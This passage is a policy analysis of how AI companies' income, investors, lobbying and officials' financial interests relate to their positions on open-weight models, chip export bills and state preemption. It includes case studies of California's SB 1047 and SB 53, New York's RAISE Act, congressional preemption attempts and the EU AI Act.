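| Google | Advertising, cloud and closed models (2025) | Anthropic (Nov 2026) | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | No position on GAIN AI Act (Nov 2025) | For (Mar 2025) | Voluntary at first, later required (Jul 2026) |
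| Meta | Advertising (2025) | – | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | No position on GAIN AI Act (Nov 2025) | – | – |
| Microsoft | Cloud (Oct 2025) | OpenAI (Oct 2025), Anthropic (Nov 2026) | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | For GAIN AI Act (Nov 2025) | – | – |
| Amazon | Cloud (Jul 2026) | OpenAI (Feb 2026), Anthropic (Nov 2026) | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | Reportedly for GAIN AI Act (Nov 2025) | – | – |
| Nvidia | Chips (Nov 2025) | OpenAI (Feb 2026), Anthropic (early 2026), Safe Superintelligence (Jul 2026) | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | Against GAIN AI Act (Nov 2025) | – | – |
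| Andreessen Horowitz | Gains on start-up shares (Jul 2026) | – | Signed letter (Jul 2026) | – | For, through its founders' donations (Aug 2025) | – |

The signatures come from the list attached to the letter that Nvidia and Microsoft published. Ammon News reports most of the positions on the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 bill that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic's prospectus on its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The entries on preemption and testing are based on OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House, the labs' proposals of summer 2026, Amodei's November essay and the donor records of Leading the Future.

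### How often income gets it right

Scoring the table requires deciding which policy positions a company's income predicts. Suppose that companies selling closed models would refuse to sign the letter and everyone else would sign it. Nvidia would oppose the GAIN AI Act, and the American companies that buy or rent its chips would support it. Companies that face state AI laws, or invest in firms that might face them, would want a single federal law.

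On those assumptions, income correctly predicts six of the eight decisions on the letter, missing Google and OpenAI. It predicts four of six positions on the chip bill, missing Google and Meta, and three of four on preemption, missing Anthropic. The total is 13 out of 18, the same score as guessing that every company would sign the letter, support the chip bill and want preemption. Income does better than that guess only on the chip bill, where it correctly identifies Nvidia as an exception.

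The count leaves out mandatory testing because income could explain either position. A lab might oppose tests to avoid delays or support them to burden its rivals.

It also leaves out OpenAI's position on chips, for which the recent evidence is indirect. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sent Congress a letter asking it to drop three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. ITI's members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and its spokesperson said that the membership was "aligned". But Anthropic supported all three bills and quit ITI over the letter, so an association's letter is a poor guide to what each member wants.

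Income predicted the letter's first signers better than it predicted the final list. On the first day, predictions based on income were wrong about only one of the eight companies, Amazon, which did not announce its signature until the following Monday. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Their sources of income had not changed in two days, so something else must have persuaded them to sign.

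### Why Google and OpenAI signed

The companies may have feared the precedent a ban would set. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may worry about the government dictating which models companies can offer. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had needed to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. If the government can ban Moonshot's model, it can also delay OpenAI's next one, which would cost OpenAI money. OpenAI's signature would then be consistent with self-interest, even though it does not fit a simple division between closed and open models.

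Companies may also have given up little by signing the letter. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay from the venture firm Foundation Capital, argues that OpenAI lost little by endorsing it while reportedly lobbying against Chinese open models in private. The evidence for that lobbying is thin, but the essay is right that signing left OpenAI free to seek limits on Chinese models. OpenAI also has an open-weight model. Open models threaten Google less than a company that only sells closed ones, because Google's cloud business can rent out the computing power to run them.

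Companies that buy models tend to be more open about their interests. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a coding platform built on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he said everyone would welcome given what they were spending on AI. In Replit's early tests, Kimi K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design.

### Why Anthropic did not

The venture investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's refusal to money. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes him as saying that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Open weights also compete with OpenAI's and Google's closed models, so Gurley's explanation would have predicted that those two companies would refuse as well.

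Amodei gave a different reason in Anthropic's statement. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". That belief would suit a lab that sells closed models, though Amodei had argued for years that nobody can withdraw published weights. Axios offers another explanation, describing Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational even when the two companies' views and commercial interests are close.

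The Next Web also found an inconsistency. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the company objected that similar abilities were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders then signed a letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Much the same argument could be made against a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic could answer that it wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and could withdraw, which is different from releasing one permanently. The Next Web considers that answer coherent but "extremely convenient".

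The two labs differ on state law too, despite selling similar products. The version of the Massachusetts bill that Anthropic first endorsed required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings, and it let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these, according to Axios. The income theory might still explain the difference, since Anthropic's business customers may pay more for a reputation for caution than ChatGPT's users will. But with enough distinctions like this, the theory could explain any position after the fact.

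### Investors who oppose their own labs

Anthropic's investors have not brought its positions into line with their own. Nvidia announced its investment in Anthropic in its results for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Eight months later, Anthropic left ITI to support bills that would reduce Nvidia's foreign chip sales.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own part of Anthropic, and all four signed the open-weights letter that Anthropic refused to sign. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, announced the company's signature on the day Amodei published his statement. Garman said Amazon supported the letter's direction, though some elements needed further definition. He pointed out that Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, had offered open-weight models since 2023. Bedrock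 also sells Anthropic's Claude, so Amazon earns money whether customers choose Claude or an open-weight model.

Amazon still had a lot to lose if open models hurt Anthropic. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion in June, and Amazon had booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on it in the first quarter. If competition from open models cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, Amazon would lose about $7 billion to $8 billion on paper. But Amazon's signature was one of more than 200, so it hardly affected whether a ban would happen. If it reduced the chance of a ban by one percentage point, Amazon's expected loss would be about $75 million, which it could easily accept to please its cloud customers.

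For Nvidia, chip sales matter far more than any one investment. NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue for a single quarter. A policy that raised those sales by 3 percent would add about $6 billion a year in revenue. If the same policy cut the value of the $30 billion Nvidia has committed to OpenAI by a tenth, Nvidia would lose $3 billion once. Even after the cost of making the extra chips, the added profit could exceed that loss within a year or so.

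Many investors also own shares in competing labs. Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Forlini, put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. An investor that owns 5 percent of each of two labs gains nothing from a rule that moves $100 billion of value from one to the other, but it would gain from a rule that protected both from open-weight models. Owning shares in several closed labs should make an investor more likely to support restrictions on open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and still opposed such restrictions, which suggests that their other businesses mattered more to them or that they expected a ban to fail.

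The evidence on financial investors is thinner. Brad Gerstner's investment firm, Altimeter, owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*. The Milken Institute's *Brad Gerstner* says the firm has also taken large positions in Google, Facebook and Nvidia. On the podcast *All-In*, Gerstner dismissed worries about the labs' profitability, saying that their gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) were "exploding higher". Someone who believes that has little reason to demand protection from cheap models, but Gerstner's remark was about profits, not restrictions. Altimeter did not sign the letter. General Catalyst, a venture firm that Fortune counts among Anthropic's backers, is a clearer case because it did sign.

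### What investors can make a lab do

Anthropic's board had seven seats before the company's share sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled four seats, one of them vacant, and that ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two more. Investors who held voting preferred shares chose only one director, Yasmin Razavi. Issuing some kinds of new stock without her consent could trigger clauses that protect investors from dilution. The investors' rights agreement probably gave her other powers too, but it is not public.

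Amazon and Google have held non-voting shares since the share sale. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, such shares generally gain votes if their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the founders' special share would still outvote them.

The founders' control has limits. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Outside shareholders could therefore gain influence over Anthropic's policy after a dispute or several departures, although the Trust would still choose most of the directors.

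The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan as saying that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from shareholder pressure. This suggests that the founders expected such pressure, but not that anyone had applied it. Suppliers can also press a lab in other ways, such as withholding promised money or computing power. There is no documented case of an investor using these methods to change a frontier lab's position on AI policy, but private threats would seldom become public. Anthropic's continued opposition to Nvidia on chips after taking its money is better evidence against investor influence.

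### Officials with money in AI

Investors can also influence policy by entering government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The Times also reported that he had pushed to remove obstacles for AI companies, which could bring Nvidia and other giants as much as $200 billion in new sales, and that his advice had sometimes gone against national security recommendations.

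Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. Sacks received two waivers, which stated that he would sell most of his AI and crypto assets, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance.

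Sacks rejected the accusation. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'* quotes him complaining that whenever he disproved one allegation, the New York Times "pivoted to the next". According to All Global News, his spokesperson said he had followed the rules for special government employees, who serve part-time or temporarily, and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which investments he must sell. His lawyers accused the Times of setting out to find a conflict of interest.

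An official who follows the rules can still have a financial interest, because a waiver permits him to act despite it. But a count of 449 stakes does not show how much the stakes are worth or which policy would help them most. If most of these companies build on other firms' models, as start-ups usually do, they would benefit from the cheap open-weight models and light regulation that Sacks favours. He may also favour them because he thinks they are good for the country. The administration has not always followed his preferences. In 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market and considered punishing Chinese developers whose models he had defended.

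His formal role has since become less clear. The Next Web called him a former adviser in July 2026, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that month that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His status matters because the conflict-of-interest law covers government employees and may not cover informal advisers.

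Sacks's firm also has links to political advocacy. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) describes a Utah filing that names three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI red tape. Two are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded. The third appears to be a political consultant who oversees Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. People who manage the investments of Sacks's firm therefore have a say in a campaign for policies that he recommends to the president, though the filing does not show that Sacks directs the group.

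President Trump also has financial interests in AI. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that his family's businesses had become increasingly intertwined with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology. Unlike his recent predecessors, he has not put his assets in a blind trust, in which an independent manager invests them without telling the owner how. He has also kept trading stocks in office. The criminal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents, so the main checks on him are disclosure, Congress and the voters.

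## How far do lobbying and advocacy change the rules?

A large lobbying budget and allies in the White House do not guarantee that a company gets the rules it wants. Research on American politics finds only a weak link between what interest groups spend and what they get. AI companies have so far been better at stopping or weakening new rules than at persuading legislators to pass the laws they ask for.

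### What research on other industries has found

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little on American campaigns when government decisions were worth so much. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines the same question with data from the 2000 elections. Defence contractors and their staff gave candidates and parties $13.2 million that year, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. If donations reliably bought contracts, companies should have given much more. Yet 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no committee for making campaign donations, and the average donation from such committees was $1,700, far below the legal limit of $10,000.

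The three researchers also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or an effect against the donors' interests. They then ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 scores for how often members vote with business. In the most common version of the test, an extra $60,000 from companies raised a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

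They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. That explanation made sense when the average individual gave $115, but it is less convincing for the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $50 million to a super PAC, a kind of committee that did not exist when the study came out.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied whole policy disputes instead of votes. To avoid choosing only famous disputes, they asked lobbyists to name the issue they had worked on most recently, as the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010) explains. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed for four years. According to UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, they interviewed more than 300 people and studied 20,000 lobbying reports. They found that 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, that the richer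 side won about half the time, and that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

One reason is that rich groups often face other rich groups, or work alongside poor ones, so both sides have money. Another is that opponents can block a change at many points, which favours whoever likes the existing policy. That policy may itself result from earlier lobbying, so a low success rate for new campaigns does not show that money has had little influence over time. Most American AI companies began with almost no rules specific to their products, which gave those that opposed regulation the advantage.

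Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, shows how lobbying can achieve little and still be a good investment. Kang tracked 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008, including when they moved from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill, then became law in the bank bailout. Because lobbying reports give only total spending across all subjects, Kang used a model to estimate how much each of four groups of energy companies spent on each proposal.

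On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group that faced no other lobbying would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. But the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to a group, so a 1.2-point change was worth about $6 million, twice the cost. Kang estimated the average return at 137 to 152 percent. The positive return follows partly from the model's assumption that companies stop spending when another dollar would only break even. If early dollars achieve more than later ones, this assumption makes lobbying look profitable overall.

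OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025. If lobbying worked the same way for AI as for energy, spending that sum on a single unopposed proposal would have changed its chance of enactment by about 1.2 percentage points. The effect could be larger, since Kang (2015) notes in a blog post that lobbying may also determine which proposals Congress considers. The effect may also depend on who is lobbying. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the American climate bill of 2009, which found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

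Researchers have trouble measuring the effect of lobbying because companies don't spend at random. They give to politicians who already agree with them, and they lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which the government restricted both companies' models. Officials' alarm at what the models could do is a likelier cause of the restrictions than the lobbying, but someone who looked only at the timing could conclude that the lobbying caused them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration went from dismissing safety concerns to something like "a mild panic".

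Companies can also influence policy without lobbying, for example by going to court. Anthropic first won relief from the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in March 2026, when a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. An appeals court later upheld the label.

### How AI companies reach officials

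*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews from early 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The interviewers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the most common answers, out of 17 interviews.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
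| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Influence through the media | 7 | – |

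A former congressional aide said companies like to argue about technical details because it gives them the same advantage the military has in debates about strategy, where it knows far more of the statistics and can always produce new ones. Only four experts named donations as an important channel of influence, though that was before the AI super PACs existed.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of those three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. These are informed opinions about which channels companies use, but they cannot show how often those channels work. The researchers also excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, who might have described the same meetings differently.

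Written comments to federal agencies are better documented than dinners. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to find and classify the sources each comment cited.

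Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, but when they did, nearly two-thirds of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

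Tran and colleagues found little support for information capture through public comments alone. However, they excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material, and many of the businesses they studied do not develop AI. They also did not measure whether agencies followed the advice. In a study they cite of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

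Companies can also use safety research as an argument against binding rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that labs describe their safety tests as rigorous when they base voluntary promises on them, but as immature when legislators want to make testing compulsory. OpenAI told the government in 2023 that it should help the "nascent" practice of testing to mature. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the same immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research makes the voluntary promises look more scientific without making them binding.

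Both descriptions of the tests can be true, because a company can rely on an imperfect test and replace it next month, whereas legislators may need years to amend a law. The argument would be self-serving if a company kept making it however good the tests became, but Anthropic had stopped making it by June 2026 and wanted mandatory testing. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques are useless, and they do not measure how many officials the argument has persuaded.

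### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes such as a biological attack. Large parts of the technology industry opposed it "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such models instead, and Anthropic asked for amendments. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source developers throughout the bill.

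Legislators amended the bill heavily in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state regulator | A division for frontier models | A small board | None |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | None, but developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
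| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each violation, whether or not anyone is harmed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Not required |

In August, Anthropic got much of what it had asked for, including the removal of the new division and narrower penalties. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI and the other opponents had wanted. The AI Alliance never got the general open-source exception it had sought, but the veto made the exception unnecessary.

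When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. This was an argument for a broader law, which the industry did not want. He also had political reasons to hesitate, because prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill and much of the industry is based in the state. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so general hostility to regulating AI does not explain the veto. Lobbying could well have tipped a close decision, but nobody outside his office can tell whether it did.

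Expert advice is a good alternative explanation for the mildness of SB 53. After the veto, Newsom consulted a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended public disclosure, reporting of dangerous incidents, whistleblower protection and outside checks on developers' claims. SB 53 contains the first three. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Since the experts had favoured outside checks, its removal looks more like a concession to the companies.

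OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. It got part of what it asked for, because the state can accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. But companies can no longer quietly abandon their safety promises. Labs had published these voluntarily, and California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own.

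### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She and legislators instead agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and she signed it in December.

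The companies gained most from the removal of the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Without it, a developer has to disclose its safety practices but can decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The negotiators also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. This mattered less because even the original $10 million maximum was under 0.1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

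The companies did not get the New York act vetoed or rewritten to match the California law. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI has since praised the act, which suggests it finds the result acceptable.

Lobbying is one explanation for the changes. Leading the Future began attacking the act's co-author, Alex Bores, the month before Hochul signed it. But New York governors often demand changes to bills the legislature has passed. Hochul could also follow SB 53, which became law only after New York's legislators had passed their version, and matching it answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. About a week before she signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave her a reason to prefer a law that resembled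 one already in force.

### Congress: the attempts at preemption

In Washington, the companies that wanted federal preemption of state AI laws had to change existing policy, and they failed. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for preemption in March 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money, then tried to shorten it to five years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

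That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Some of his colleagues probably did the same because they saw no point in defending a measure that had already lost. But the ban was clearly in serious trouble before the vote.

Much of that trouble came from people with no stake in AI companies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to their states losing the power to make laws. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to preserve a law in her home state of Tennessee that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices. The industry was also divided, since Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. This resembles the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, in which a well-funded side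 faced determined opponents and a system that makes change difficult.

Leading the Future started the next month. Its founders may have planned it already, but the timing is consistent with companies and investors spending more after a defeat. Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, and the threat did not stop states from passing new ones. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that went further than California's by requiring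 yearly independent audits.

Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, supported preemption, so the order could reflect his influence as much as any company's. Trump had also called for a single national standard. Whoever persuaded him, an order that needed only his signature was much easier to obtain than a bill that needed a majority in both houses of Congress.

### Europe: the AI Act, its code of practice and the delays

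The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI according to use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and companies tried to keep such rules out of the Act. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* cites an employee of a European think tank who said that 77 percent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

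ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose models hard to ignore, and the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to regulate them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising developer, Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been the country's digital minister. Two of the interviewed experts independently mentioned his lobbying for a provision that would exempt the company.

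The final deal in December 2023 imposed binding duties on general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful. The companies had lost the main argument, but they did succeed in narrowing the rules. Most developers only have to provide documentation and respect copyright. As OpenAI had asked, a general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models are among the most powerful.

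In 2021 Google asked lawmakers to make clear that the act would not apply to open-source software. Yew and Judge present the act's treatment of such software as a success for Google, but the final exemption is much narrower than Google's request. It excludes open-source systems that are high-risk, involve banned practices or must inform people that they are dealing with AI. Many independent programmers and researchers also wanted an exemption, so Google's request may have made little difference. National governments' hopes for companies like Mistral probably did more to soften the act than any American lab's lobbying, although Mistral worked hard to encourage those hopes.

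The act left many details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they follow the law. Experts wrote it in several drafts, with comments from companies, civil society groups and others. The AI Accountability Lab says that each stage weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional, but it describes its work as interpretive and does not claim to show what caused the changes. The final version, from July 2025, still asks developers of the most powerful models to use independent evaluators, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, which suggests that the companies did not write the code to suit themselves.

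That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices by 12 months. The companies had also wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, but the Commission kept those duties, which had begun in August.

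The AI Accountability Lab accuses the Commission of uncritically accepting the industry's call to simplify the act. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and the rules would have been hard to enforce without them. European leaders were also worried about slow growth, and the Trump administration was pressing them to loosen their technology laws. Frontier labs gain little directly from the delay. Most of the postponed duties fall on companies that build or use AI for purposes like screening job applicants or deciding who gets a bank loan, so those companies gain more.
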